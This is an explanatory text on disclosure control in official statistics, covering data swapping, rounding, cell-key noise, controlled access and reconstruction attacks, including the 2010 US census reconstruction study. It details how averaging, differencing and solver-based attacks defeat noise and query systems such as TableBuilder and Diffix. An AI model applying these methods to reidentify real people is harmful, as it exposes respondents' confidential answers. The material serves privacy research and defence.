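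In the version that sdcTools describes, the agency scores each record by how few others in its area resemble it. A record that is unique in its area scores 1, and one in a group of ten scores 0.1. The agency swaps the high-scoring records, working from the largest areas to the smallest, then swaps others until it reaches a chosen overall rate. Zayatz says that for the 2000 census the Bureau swapped a small percentage of households, concentrating on those in very small areas and those that were racially isolated.

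The Bureau kept the rate secret because swapping protects people only by creating doubt. If it swapped one household in 50 at random and everyone knew it, a reader who recognised a neighbour in a table could be 98% sure that the details were right. Targeting creates more doubt about the households that need it most, but a reader who knew the targeting rules and the rates could work out how much. For this reason, sdcTools advises agencies to explain their methods but not the exact settings.

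Because the details of swapping are secret, researchers can't correct their results for it. The Bureau tested how much swapping had distorted its 2000 tables and judged the effect minimal compared with errors from people who hadn't replied or had replied wrongly. But it kept the test results confidential too, so outsiders couldn't check them. Some distortions are easy to spot. In a case PRB calls infamous, the Bureau swapped the 2010 census records of a white married couple on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household. A higher swapping rate would protect more people but distort more figures, and according to sdcTools, rates above about 10% can quickly make tables much less useful.

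When the swapping rate is low, most households stay where they were. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) calls the methods of 2010 and earlier "no match" for modern reidentification, largely because of an experiment on the 2010 data that a later chapter describes. The Bureau can't return to swapping under the 2026 policy.

### Rounding

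Rounding is a form of coarsening. If an agency rounds every count to the nearest five, a published 5 could mean anything from 3 to 7. But agencies usually round totals separately from the cells that make them up, so a reader can compare the two.

One example in sdcTools is an area with three men and three women. Each figure is rounded to the nearest 5, so the table gives 5 men, 5 women and a total of 5. There must be at least three of each and no more than seven people altogether, so there are three or four men and three or four women. The rounding was supposed to leave five possible values for each figure, but here it leaves two.

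With more groups, rounded figures can reveal the exact counts. Suppose four teams each have three people who plan to leave. The agency rounds each 3 up to 5 and the total of 12 down to 10. A reader can tell from the 5s that each team has at least three such people, so the total is at least 12. The rounded total of 10 means that it is also at most 12, so each team must have exactly three.

If users can define their own groups, they can work out a rounded count by adding people to the group. Suppose 12 people in sales plan to leave, and the system, which rounds to the nearest 5, reports 10. A user in another department who also plans to leave asks for the count in a group made up of sales and himself. The answer is 15, because 13 rounds up, so he knows that the count for sales was 12. sdcTools recommends against using this kind of rounding to protect people.

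Random rounding is less predictable. An agency that rounds to multiples of five might turn a count of 6 into 5 four times out of five and into 10 the rest of the time, so that the average is still 6. But if the same count appears in several tables and the agency rounds it afresh each time, a reader who sees both 5 and 10 knows that the count lies between 6 and 9, and can estimate it from the proportion of tens.

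In controlled rounding, software chooses which cells to round up and which to round down so that each table still adds up, leaving readers no contradictions to exploit. According to sdcTools, it is generally the most effective method for tables of counts. Individual figures can be some way off, though. In the rounded version of the earlier example, an area with one man appears to have five, and an area with three men appears to have none. The software can handle tables of about 150,000 cells directly, and larger ones in pieces, but it struggles with sets of linked tables. The same cell may then have different values in different tables, which readers can again compare.

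### Adding a little noise, always the same

Another option is to add a small random number to every count. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) developed such a method for its 2006 census, and users can now make their own census tables online with TableBuilder.

If the system picked a new random number every time, users could remove it by repeating the question. Suppose it adds a whole number between −2 and 2, each equally likely. If the manager asks for the same count 100 times and averages the answers, the error will typically be about 0.14, so rounding the average will almost always give her the true count. Reusing the same random number when the wording is repeated wouldn't prevent this, because she can describe the same group in many ways, so the system has to recognise when two questions cover the same people.

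The cell key method gives each record a permanent random number, called a record key. To fill in a cell, the system adds up the keys of everyone in it, drops the whole-number part and looks up the remainder in a table for the amount to add or subtract. In an example from sdcTools, three men have keys of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The sum is 1.8, so the remainder is 0.8. The table gives +1 for that remainder, and the system publishes 4 instead of 3. It will do so every time those three men make up a cell, however the user describes them. Bach (2020), in *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics*, calls this principle "same participants, same noise".

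It also weakens differencing. All 12 staff and the 11 longer-serving ones are different sets of people, so the noise added to each is unrelated. If the true difference is 1, the manager could see anything from −3 to 5.

The tables no longer add up, because each cell has its own noise. sdcTools gives the example of 1,000 men, 1,100 women and 16 non-binary people in an area with a published total of 2,109. Publishing averages beside the altered counts can also reveal the true counts. In another example, a cell of eight people appears as nine, next to their true average age of 11.25. A reader who knows that counts change by at most two can tell that the true number is between 7 and 11. Whole-number ages can average 11.25 only if the number of people is a multiple of four, so it must be 8.

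### Tests of TableBuilder and Diffix

*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes a way round the rule that the same people get the same noise. An attacker splits 12 suburbs into two sets, asks how many people live in each, and adds the answers to get the true total plus two pieces of noise. There are 2,047 ways to split 12 suburbs in two, and each gives the same true total with new noise, because the sets contain different people. Averaging the results reveals the total. To find the population of a thirteenth suburb, the attacker repeats the process with that suburb included and subtracts the first total. This works even if the system suppresses the thirteenth suburb's own figure, because the attacker only asks about it as part of a larger set.

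For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the attack on synthetic data instead of the real Australian census. They queried the data through an interface that ran TableBuilder's algorithm, with noise of up to 2 either way and suppression of counts of 4 or fewer, and tried to recover the counts for all 107 values of one characteristic. With 100 queries per value they got 104 right, and with 400 they got all 107, including six that the system had suppressed. On an extract of real US census data, with noise of up to 5, they recovered about 93% of the counts with 500 queries per value.

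The ABS acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder and told Asghar and Kaafar that it would cap the number of queries per user, audit usage logs and give unregistered users only highly aggregated data. They doubted this would be enough, because an attacker can hide the attack queries among ordinary ones, and 100 queries already removed most of the noise. They calculated that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries need twice as much noise.

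Bach, who works for the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, replied that the danger comes from letting users invent their own tables. An agency that publishes a fixed set can count the ways to reconstruct each figure and set the amount of noise accordingly. He did this for the 2021 EU census. With the same-noise rule, a reader could reconstruct a total population figure in 2,775 ways (6,378 without the rule) and a count by sex and age in 458. He calculated that noise with a variance of about 3, a typical error of less than 2, would keep the chance of averaging out the noise in even the most exposed figure below 68%. That is a weak guarantee for a single figure, though the detailed cells that might identify someone can be reconstructed in far fewer ways. This approach also doesn't help TableBuilder, whose users invent their own tables.

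Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak, let analysts ask an unlimited number of questions. It suppressed counts below a threshold that varied slightly, averaging about four, and added two pieces of noise for every condition in a question. One depended only on the wording of the condition, and the other also depended on which people matched the question.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the second piece made the system vulnerable. An attacker asks a pair of questions that cover exactly the same people unless the target has, for example, a certain illness. If the target doesn't have it, most of the noise is identical in the two answers and cancels out. If the target does, the sets differ by one person and the noise doesn't match. The attacker then repeats the pair with a condition that excludes no one, such as "age is not 15" in a database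 of adults, to get new noise for the same people. Tested on the researchers' own copy of the system with four datasets, the attack correctly inferred a private attribute for 87% to 97% of all records, usually with a few hundred queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries still worked on 55% of people, with 92% accuracy.

The attacker had to know many facts about each target, from six in one dataset to 40 in another. Aircloak had said that real datasets rarely met the assumptions of an earlier version of the attack, and the researchers developed this one partly in response.

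In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) attacked Aircloak's real product, Diffix, under a programme that offered up to $5,000 for successful attacks. The data covered 827 loans from a Czech bank. Diffix blocked most ways of selecting arbitrary groups of clients, so they selected groups by doing arithmetic on the ID numbers. They asked 3,500 questions about each of four groups of between 73 and 142 loans. The typical error in each answer was about 4, but they worked out without a mistake which loans had a particular status. The next chapter explains the calculation. Aircloak said it had fixed the flaw. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later and simpler version, says that analysts can't specify which people an answer includes, but still lists a variant of the attack that works on randomly assigned text identifiers.

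Finding such attacks used to take experts months. Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022) automated the search in *QuerySnout*. Their program starts with random sets of 100 questions, keeps the sets that best reveal a target's yes-or-no answer, alters them and tries again. They ran it against simplified copies of both systems, targeting people whose known characteristics were unique in the data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

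| Accuracy against | Attacker has similar data | Attacker knows all but the target's answer |
|---|---|---|
| TableBuilder's noise | 85% to 86% | 97% to 99% |
| Diffix | 78% to 80% | 88% to 92% |

For the weaker attacker, at least 97% of the accuracy came from pairs of questions that differed in one condition, so the program had reproduced the known differencing attack. Limiting the number of questions gave only partial protection, since an attack with ten questions was still 69% accurate against Diffix.

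### Controlled access

The remaining repair is to leave the data unchanged and restrict who can use it. The US Census Bureau does this for records it can't publish, such as those of individual companies. According to Zayatz, researchers submit a proposal, which must benefit the Bureau in some way. If the Bureau accepts it, they take an oath that binds them to confidentiality like the Bureau's own staff. They then work at one of its research data centres (there were nine in 2007), and staff review their results before publication.

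Felix Ritchie and colleagues at ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory developed a general version of this approach called the Five Safes. It breaks the decision to grant access into five questions: whether the project is a proper use of the data (safe projects), whether the researchers will follow the rules (safe people), whether the place where they work prevents misuse (safe settings), how much the records could reveal (safe data), and whether the results could expose anyone (safe outputs). Strong safeguards in one area can make up for weak ones in another. For example, researchers in a locked room can use detailed records that would be unsafe on a website.

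Minimum group size falls under the last question, and in many secure centres it is only a rule of thumb. A human checker can approve a cell of six if it reveals nothing, and refuse a cell of 60 if everyone in it gave the same answer. Defenders argue that the threshold was only meant to be one layer among several. Researchers in the centre can already see the individual records, so they don't need trackers to find out what someone said. The threshold is there to stop them from carelessly releasing a table that reveals someone's data. On this view, we learn little about how well a secure centre protects people by showing that a determined attacker can defeat a threshold of ten.

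Gadotti and colleagues, who attack such systems, support this argument. They recommend that query systems identify their users, watch for suspicious patterns, restrict the kinds of question and make questions slower or more expensive. The Census Bureau's query system for the 2000 census had several layers of protection. It used records the Bureau had already swapped, checked both the question and the resulting table, and was open only to certain data centres and a group of testers.

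But once results leave a secure centre, anyone can read them, and the other layers no longer apply. Two research teams can each publish a table that is harmless on its own, and an outsider can subtract one from the other to learn about an individual. To prevent this, checkers would have to compare each table with everything other teams had published from the same records, which is the auditing problem again. Controlled access also excludes most people who use official statistics. A local councillor who wants the number of pensioners in a ward won't write a research proposal and swear an oath, so the agency still has to publish tables.

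The defence is weakest in tools that use the threshold without the other layers. The manager who looks up her staff's survey results needs no approval and takes no oath. She works at her own desk, and nobody checks which figures she compares.

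## Rebuilding records from many totals

Differencing and trackers expose one person at a time, and the attacker has to find the right figures to compare. In reconstruction, the attacker uses all the published figures at once to try to recover the whole file of individual records. The attacker treats each unknown detail about each person as a variable, and each published figure as a condition that the variables must meet. A program then searches for files that meet every condition. If the publisher has not altered the figures, the real file meets every condition, so if only one file does, it must be the real one.

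### A block of seven people

*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) works through an invented block with seven residents. A statistical agency asks for each resident's age, sex, race and marital status, and withholds any statistic that covers fewer than three people, which is a minimum group size rule with k = 3. The rule blanks out seven of the 14 rows in the agency's table: single adults, Black males, white males, white females, and residents aged under 5, under 18, and 64 or over.

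| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black females | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

Garfinkel and colleagues count 317,750 possible combinations of ages for the three males. Their median age is 30, so the middle one is 30. Their mean age is 44, so the three ages add up to 132, and the ages of the youngest and oldest add up to 102. That leaves 30 combinations, from 1, 30 and 101 to 30, 30 and 72.

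The other rows rule out 29 of these 30 combinations. Four residents are Black and three of them are female, so there is one Black male, which leaves two white males and one white female. (In the article, the agency has hidden extra cells to prevent subtraction, but these three counts are still easy to recover.) The four females' ages add up to 4 × 33.5, or 134. The three Black females' ages add up to 110, since 3 × 36.7 is 110.1 and ages are whole numbers. So the white female is 24. The three white residents' ages add up to 72, which leaves 48 for the two white males. All three males' ages add up to 132, so the Black male is 84. The only combination that includes an 84-year-old is 18, 30 and 84.

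One of the three Black females is 36, the median, and the other two ages add up to 74, so the 84-year-old must be the oldest of the four Black residents. The median age of the four is 51, halfway between the ages of the second and third oldest, who are the oldest female and the 36-year-old. So the oldest female is 66 and the youngest is 8.

Only marital status is left to work out. The married adults' ages add up to 216 and everyone's add up to 266, so the three single residents' ages add up to 50. Nobody under 15 can marry in this example, so the 8-year-old is single and the other two single residents' ages add up to 42. Only the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old have ages that add up to 42, so they are the other two.

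| Age | Sex | Race | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Female | Black | Single |
| 18 | Male | White | Single |
| 24 | Female | White | Single |
| 30 | Male | White | Married |
| 36 | Female | Black | Married |
| 66 | Female | Black | Married |
| 84 | Male | Black | Married |

This takes a few minutes by hand, but a real attacker would have many blocks to get through, so Garfinkel and colleagues used software. They translated the table into 252,575 conditions on 6,755 true-or-false variables and gave these to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver guesses a value, works out what follows from it, and if it reaches a contradiction, backs up and adds a condition that rules out the same mistake. One free solver found the seven records in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop, and another took less than a tenth of a second. The first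 solver also confirmed that no other set of records fits the table.

### Hiding more rows

A blank cell also limits what the hidden count can be. Garfinkel and colleagues told their solver that the number of single adults must be 0, 1 or 2, because otherwise the agency would have published it. The seven-person block doesn't need this limit, but it matters in other tables. *iLBA* (2026) gives an example where readers can tell that four small counts each lie between 1 and 5 and a fifth lies between 0 and 4. If the agency also publishes the total of all five as 6, none of the first four can be more than 3, since the other three account for at least 3 of the 6.

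If the agency also drops any one of the block table's rows for females, males, Black residents or white residents, only one set of records still fits. If it drops both the female and male rows, eight sets fit, but they differ only in the sexes of the three white residents, so the four Black residents' records can still be worked out.

Dropping the row for Black females works better. Two sets of records then fit the remaining totals, and they have no complete record in common. In the second set, the residents are aged 2, 12, 24, 30, 36, 72 and 90. But both sets include a white female aged 24 and a married male aged 30, so a reader knows that these two people live on the block.

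A minimum of four would have hidden that row along with the rows for males and white residents. Readers could recover the mean ages of the males and the white residents by subtraction, but not the medians, and at least those two sets of records would still fit the published figures. So a higher minimum protects this block somewhat, because the agency publishes fewer figures. But the size of the smallest published group is a poor guide to the risk. Three figures about groups of three exposed nobody until the reader combined them with the figures for groups of four and seven.

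Agencies that choose extra cells to hide usually test for a narrower danger than reconstruction. According to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), cell suppression guards only against readers who add, subtract and multiply by constants. The QCEW is the US government's quarterly census of employment and wages, which suppresses more than 60% of its 3.6 million cells. Reconstruction also uses medians, the fact that counts of people are whole numbers, and rules such as the minimum age for marriage. Outside figures can expose hidden cells too. For example, if Pennsylvania released extra data about its own businesses, readers might be able to work out hidden cells for businesses in New York.

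### Dinur and Nissim's result

Solving the seven-person block depends on exact figures, but in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that inexact figures can also reveal nearly everything. Suppose a file covers n people, each with a secret yes-or-no value, such as whether they plan to leave their job. The attacker knows who is in the file and can ask how many people in any group have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to E in either direction.

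*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the simpler of Dinur and Nissim's two attacks. The attacker asks about every possible group, then picks any list of n values that agrees with all the answers to within E. Such a list always exists, because the list of true values qualifies. Any list chosen this way is wrong about at most 4E people.

To see why, let A be the people whose true value is "yes" but whom the list marks "no". One of the attacker's questions was how many people in A have the value "yes". The true count is |A|, and the list's count is 0. The system's answer was within E of the true count, and the attacker accepted the list only because its count was also within E of that answer. The two counts therefore differ by at most 2E, so A has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to the people whom the list wrongly marks "yes", so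 the list contains at most 4E mistakes.

With 1,000 people and answers accurate to within 10, the attacker gets at least 960 values right, while random guessing would get about 500. The attacker doesn't need to know which people are in A, because the questions cover every group.

A minimum group size changes nothing here. Suppose the system refuses questions about groups of fewer than 100. It won't answer for A alone, but it will answer for A together with 100 people about whom the list is right. Those 100 add the same number to the true count and to the list's count, so the difference is still |A|, and A still has at most 20 members. (If the list were right about fewer than 100 people, one of the two groups of mistakes would have more than 450 members. The system would then have answered a question about that group directly, and the answer would have ruled the list out.)

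The attack is impractical because 1,000 people form more than 10³⁰⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs more accurate answers, but its number of questions grows only in proportion to n. The attacker asks about random groups, each containing about half the people. A program then looks for n numbers between 0 and 1 whose group totals match the answers to within E, and rounds each number to 0 or 1. Because fractions are allowed, the search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when n is large.

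Random groups work because a bad list is unlikely to match the system's answers for all of them. Suppose a list is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 people. A random group contains about 100 of these people. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, but the list's count for the group will still typically be off by seven or more. If the system's answers are accurate to within two or three, a few thousand random groups are almost certain to include some that rule the list out.

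In this version the number of mistakes grows with the square of E, so the attack works only if the error is well below √n, or about 32 for 1,000 people. No attack could tolerate much larger errors, because the system could answer every question from a random half of the people and double the result. Its errors would be roughly the same size as this limit, and no attacker could learn anything about the people left out. This wouldn't protect a file well, however, since the half it used would remain exposed.

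The attack still works efficiently if a quarter of the answers are wildly wrong. It also doesn't need truly random groups, because ordinary counts that combine a few characteristics, such as people with blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, can be varied enough. For some sets of questions, such as a single table that puts each person in one category, a system can give strong protection with much less error than √n.

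Cohen and Nissim used the second method in their attack on Diffix, choosing groups by arithmetic on client ID numbers. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020) explains how this produced random enough groups. Cohen and Nissim multiplied each ID number by a constant, raised the product to a fractional power and checked whether a particular digit of the result was below 5. This took only one condition, so Diffix added little noise, and it selected about half of the clients, far more than Diffix's minimum group size. Changing the constant, the power or the digit produced a new group.

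To fix this, Aircloak banned arithmetic on columns that identify individuals. In 2020 Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman did that kind of arithmetic on the latitudes of taxi pickups, and recovered with more than 95% accuracy how passengers had paid. They also recovered about 90% of the Social Security numbers in the test data by asking for the sum of one digit at a time.

### Certainty without the data

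An attacker who has rebuilt a file still needs to know whether it is correct. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, points out that Dinur and Nissim's theory doesn't mean that every database has a unique reconstruction. Several or even many files may fit the same published figures, and the attacker may have found the wrong one.

Anyone, including the attacker, can measure this danger using only the published figures. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, call the measure solution variability, which is the largest share of records that can differ between two files that both fit those figures. They calculate it by using a solver to find the two fitting files that differ the most.

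If solution variability is zero, only one file fits, and the attacker has proof that it is the right one. If it is 5%, the attacker knows that at most one record in 20 can be wrong, but not which ones. In the seven-person block, solution variability is zero with the full table. Removing the rows for females and males raises it to three records out of seven, and removing the row for Black females raises it to all seven.

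Abowd and colleagues give an example from the 2010 census, a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. The Census Bureau published tables of sex by age for the whole block and for each race, without withholding small cells. Solution variability is zero, meaning that only one set of 16 records fits the tables, though most of the ages are ranges. One of the records is for a white, non-Hispanic man aged 67 to 69. Anyone who knows that a man of that age lives there can find his race and ethnicity in the reconstructed file.

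The Bureau swapped some households between areas before it made its tables, so even a certain reconstruction recovers only the swapped file, and the man in the record may live somewhere else. The next chapter describes what happened when Abowd and colleagues tried reconstruction on the whole country.

High solution variability protects people only if the files that fit the totals differ on the facts the attacker wants. Without the row for Black females, two versions of the seven-person block fit the remaining totals. They have no complete record in common, yet both include a 24-year-old white female.

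### Recovering part of a file

*Generate-then-Verify* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that looks for statements of the form "exactly one household on this block has these characteristics" that are true in every file that fits the published figures. A solver first produces 100 files that fit, and the attacker keeps only the statements that are true of all 100. For each remaining statement, the solver then looks for a file that fits the figures but makes the statement false. If no such file exists, the statement is certain. A query auditor would make the same calculation before releasing a figure, so software good enough to audit a large set of tables would also help someone attack them.

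Liu and colleagues tested the method on 500 blocks, ten from each state, most of them with about ten households. They treated a synthetic version of the 2010 census as the truth and used the kinds of tables that the Census Bureau published for households. Each household had ten characteristics, including its size, whether it rented or owned its home, and the age and race of the householder. The tables contained 621 counts per block, but no count combined more than four characteristics, and about nine in ten counts were zero.

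For each of the 500 blocks, more than one possible file fitted the totals, so none could be fully reconstructed with certainty. Still, the attack singled out at least one household on eight of the ten characteristics in about 40% of the blocks, and on six in more than 80%. In one block in Wayne County, Michigan, it established that exactly one household had four people, a married couple who owned their home with a mortgage, a child under 18, nobody over 65, and a Black, non-Hispanic householder aged 45 to 54. Across all the blocks, it singled out about 27% of the nearly 5,000 households on six characteristics, about 10% on eight, and only 13 households on all ten.

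An outsider could not easily have guessed these statements. Liu and colleagues calculated how likely each one was to be true of a block of the same size drawn at random from the surrounding area. The chance was under 2% for most statements and never above 50%.

They also repeated the attack on the 250 blocks of the national median size, with some counts removed. This comes close to testing a minimum group size rule.

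| Counts available to the attacker | Households singled out on six characteristics | On eight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 669 | 230 |
| All except ones | 249 | 59 |
| All except zeros | 460 | 85 |
| All except zeros and ones | 47 | 9 |

Removing only the ones, which made up about 3% of the counts, cut the number of households singled out on six characteristics by almost two-thirds. Removing the zeros as well left very few households singled out, but it meant throwing away 94% of the counts. This supports minimum group sizes, at least for tables about very small areas. Rules that exempt zeros, as the US Medicare agency's does, would leave the attacker far more counts to work with. The experiment also understates what an attacker could do, because the solver didn't use the fact that the missing counts had to be 0 or 1.

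### When few figures are enough to protect people

The household tables still gave an attacker many more counts than there were households. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) tested a much sparser release, with one count for every four people. The researchers took census data for large blocks, randomly labeled each person Hispanic or not, and published a random selection of counts from the usual block tables. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and race, knew that nobody else in the data shared all three, and had records of similar people.

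Their attack first uses a solver to check whether only one value is possible for the target. If both are possible, a statistical model trained on 20,000 simulated datasets picks the likelier one. Given one Hispanic and one non-Hispanic target, the attack ranked the two correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 64% for existing reconstruction methods. Its accuracy varied widely between people. When Mao and colleagues limited false positives to one in a thousand cases, the attack still identified 14% of the people who had the value in question. Its success rose with the number of counts published.

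Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, also reconstruct records without being certain that they are correct. They run a randomised reconstruction many times and rank the records by how often they appear. Records that appeared more often were more likely to be in the real data. Whether this harms anyone is disputed. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), in *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction*, report that the ranking doesn't help an attacker identify the people in the records or learn anyone's characteristics.

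Full reconstruction is impossible when too few totals are published. A count of 1,000 people can take 1,001 values, so 100 counts can come out in at most 1,001¹⁰⁰ ways. That is fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of yes-or-no answers, so some sets must produce identical counts, and no solver could tell them apart. Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* describes a similar result for noisy answers. A system that answers far fewer questions than there are people in the file can protect them with modest noise, but if the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of people, the noise has to be large.

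Neither result guarantees that a particular person is protected when exact figures are published. The manager who compared the totals for 12 and 11 staff needed only two counts to learn the newcomer's answer. A few exact figures protect people only if the groups overlap in ways that leave every person's value undetermined, which a publisher would have to check with a solver. A minimum group size doesn't ensure this or limit how many figures are published. A file of 1,000 people has more than 10³⁰⁰ groups of at least ten, and the rule permits a figure for each. The 2010 US census published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person.

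## The 2010 US census: the reconstruction and the dispute

The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people in about 6.2 million inhabited blocks, the smallest areas for which the US Census Bureau publishes tables. Some blocks had one resident and others had more than 1,000. The Bureau later tested whether an outsider could use the published tables to work out individual residents' answers. Abowd and colleagues, most of them current or former Bureau staff, reported the results. The Bureau used early findings to justify a new protection system for the 2020 census, and critics have disputed those findings ever since.

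### One census, two sets of rules

The Bureau published the 2010 results both as records and as tables. The records covered a sample of one person in ten, without names, and followed minimum group size rules with very high minimums. They identified an area only if at least 100,000 people lived there, and a category, such as a racial group, only if it had at least 10,000 members nationwide.

The tables covered everyone and went down to single blocks, with no minimum number of people or households. For the block tables, the Bureau relied on swapping some households between areas beforehand and on aggregation, which meant publishing totals and giving most ages in ranges. Because of the swapping, it told users not to assume that a cell of one or two revealed anything about a particular person. The study tests the belief that totals need less protection than records. It can't show how well a threshold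 on cells works, since the block tables didn't have one.

The Bureau made both products from the same swapped file. Anyone who could turn the tables back into records would have a file that the Bureau's rules forbade it to publish, one that covered every resident instead of one in ten and showed which block each lived in.

### From tables to records

One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident in 2010. The table of race shows that this person was white. The table of sex by age for white residents shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third table shows that he wasn't Hispanic. No single table contains all of this, but a reader can combine the three in a minute or two.

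Larger blocks take more work to reconstruct. Two of the tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21 and mostly ranges of two to five years after that. An attacker can therefore list every resident's sex and age group directly from these counts, and then has to work out only each person's race and ethnicity.

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. These 34 sets contain about 5 billion independent statistics, or 16 per person, out of the more than 150 billion that the Bureau published. The researchers fed these statistics into Gurobi, a commercial solver, which found a set of records for each block that matched all the totals.

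In 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, solution variability was zero, meaning that only one set of records fits the tables. These are mostly small blocks, with 22 residents on average, against 114 in the others. Nationwide, any other file that fits the tables can differ from the reconstructed one in at most 20.1% of its records. Extra tables help the attacker, since with two fewer sets of tables, solution variability was zero in only 65% of blocks, home to 83 million people.

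The certainty applies to the swapped file, with ages in groups. The Bureau also compared the reconstruction with the original answers. Of the 308.7 million reconstructed records, 91.9% matched a real person on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Only 46.6% matched on exact age instead of age group. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 74% matched using age groups. The match rate for the swapped file was no higher, so almost all the errors there came from swapping.

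### Attaching names

Reconstructed records have no names. To add them, an attacker needs a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age as someone on the list and copies its race and ethnicity onto that person's entry. Abowd and colleagues checked these matches against people's real census answers.

They tried this with two lists. The first combined data that the Bureau had bought from four marketing and data companies around 2010. Only 106 million of its 287 million usable entries agreed with a census record on person, block, sex and age group. The second list came from the census, with race and ethnicity removed, and represented what an attacker with very good information might have. It covered 276 million people, because the rest had given too little information for the Bureau to identify them reliably.

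With the commercial list, the attack attached a race and ethnicity to 166 million people and was right about 68 million of them, or 41%. With the accurate list, it did so for 268 million and was right about 208 million, or 78%. These figures don't show how much the reconstruction helped the attacker, because most people in most blocks have the same race and ethnicity as their neighbours.

### Learning about a person or a community

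Lincoln County, West Virginia, had 20,463 residents in the 2020 census, and 96.7% of them identified as white alone. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can guess that she is white and will probably be right. Abowd and colleagues don't count this as a breach of confidentiality. The guess would be just as good if Jane had never filled in the form, because it relies on what the other residents reported.

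They propose a test based on this, under which an inference breaches someone's confidentiality if an attacker could not have made it nearly as well if the tables had been built without that person's record. Running the test exactly would mean removing each person in the country in turn, swapping the households again and rebuilding every table, so they instead compared the attack with two simple ways of guessing. One assigns everybody the most common race and ethnicity in their block. The other guesses at random in proportion to the block's mix, so in a block that is 90% white it guesses "white" nine times out of ten.

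Nationally, the attack did little better than the first kind of guessing when both used the accurate list, and worse when both used the commercial one (41% against 46%). The attack's advantage appears among people who are unlike their neighbours. Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. Without the Asian resident's record, the tables would show nine white people, and both kinds of guessing would get that resident's race wrong. An attacker who gets it right must be using information from that resident's own census form.

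Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at the people most exposed in this way. They live in blocks where only one set of records fits, their race or ethnicity differs from the block's most common, and nobody else in the block has the same sex and age group. There were 3.4 million of them on the accurate list. The table gives the share of the attacker's inferences that were correct, using that list:

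| Source of the inference | Everyone | The 3.4 million most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| The swapped file itself | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| Most common in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| In proportion to the block's mix | 66.3% | 20.2% |

For the most exposed people, publishing the tables revealed almost as much as publishing the confidential swapped file would have. The commercial list was just as accurate for the 908,000 people in this group that it covered, and the attack was correct for 95.4% of those it could match.

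The 95% counts only the people for whom the attack found a match. It found one for 2.4 million of the 3.4 million and was right about 2.3 million, or 68% of the whole group. For the other 946,000, the swapped file had no resident of the right sex and age group, presumably because the Bureau had moved the household. So swapping protected more than a quarter of the 3.4 million, but very few of those whose records stayed in place.

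The 2.5% in the table means less than it seems to, because the group contains only people whom that kind of guessing is bound to get wrong. Guessing in proportion is the fairer comparison, and its 20% is still far below the attack's 95%. Neither kind of guessing uses people's names, which often give a clue to race and ethnicity, and neither did the attack. An attacker who used names would guess better than 20% without any reconstruction, so the 75-point gap probably overstates how much reconstruction would help that attacker.

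The problem extends beyond the 3.4 million. The attack was right more than half the time for nearly 24 million people who lived in blocks of fewer than 100 residents and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block. Its accuracy for them was always more than 32 percentage points higher than that of guessing in proportion to each group's share.

### Suppression, more swapping or noise

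Abowd and colleagues also tested other protections the Bureau could have used. They applied each one to the original 2010 answers and repeated the attack. In one version they moved 5% of homes to another place in the same state, and in another they moved 50%. In a third they used the Bureau's 2020 census system, which adds random noise to the figures and is described in a later chapter.

| Protection | Reconstructed records that match a real person | Most exposed people whose race and ethnicity the attacker gets right | Accuracy where the attacker finds a match |
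|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 91.9% | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 0.15 million | 21.8% |

The 5% swapping experiment protected the most exposed people less than the Bureau's actual 2010 swapping did, because it didn't concentrate swaps on small blocks as the Bureau had. In blocks of fewer than ten people, 95% of records were recoverable under the experiment's swapping, compared with 74% under the Bureau's. Even when half the country's homes were swapped, about three in four of an attacker's matches were correct. Only the 2020 system reduced the attacker's accuracy to roughly that of guessing in proportion.

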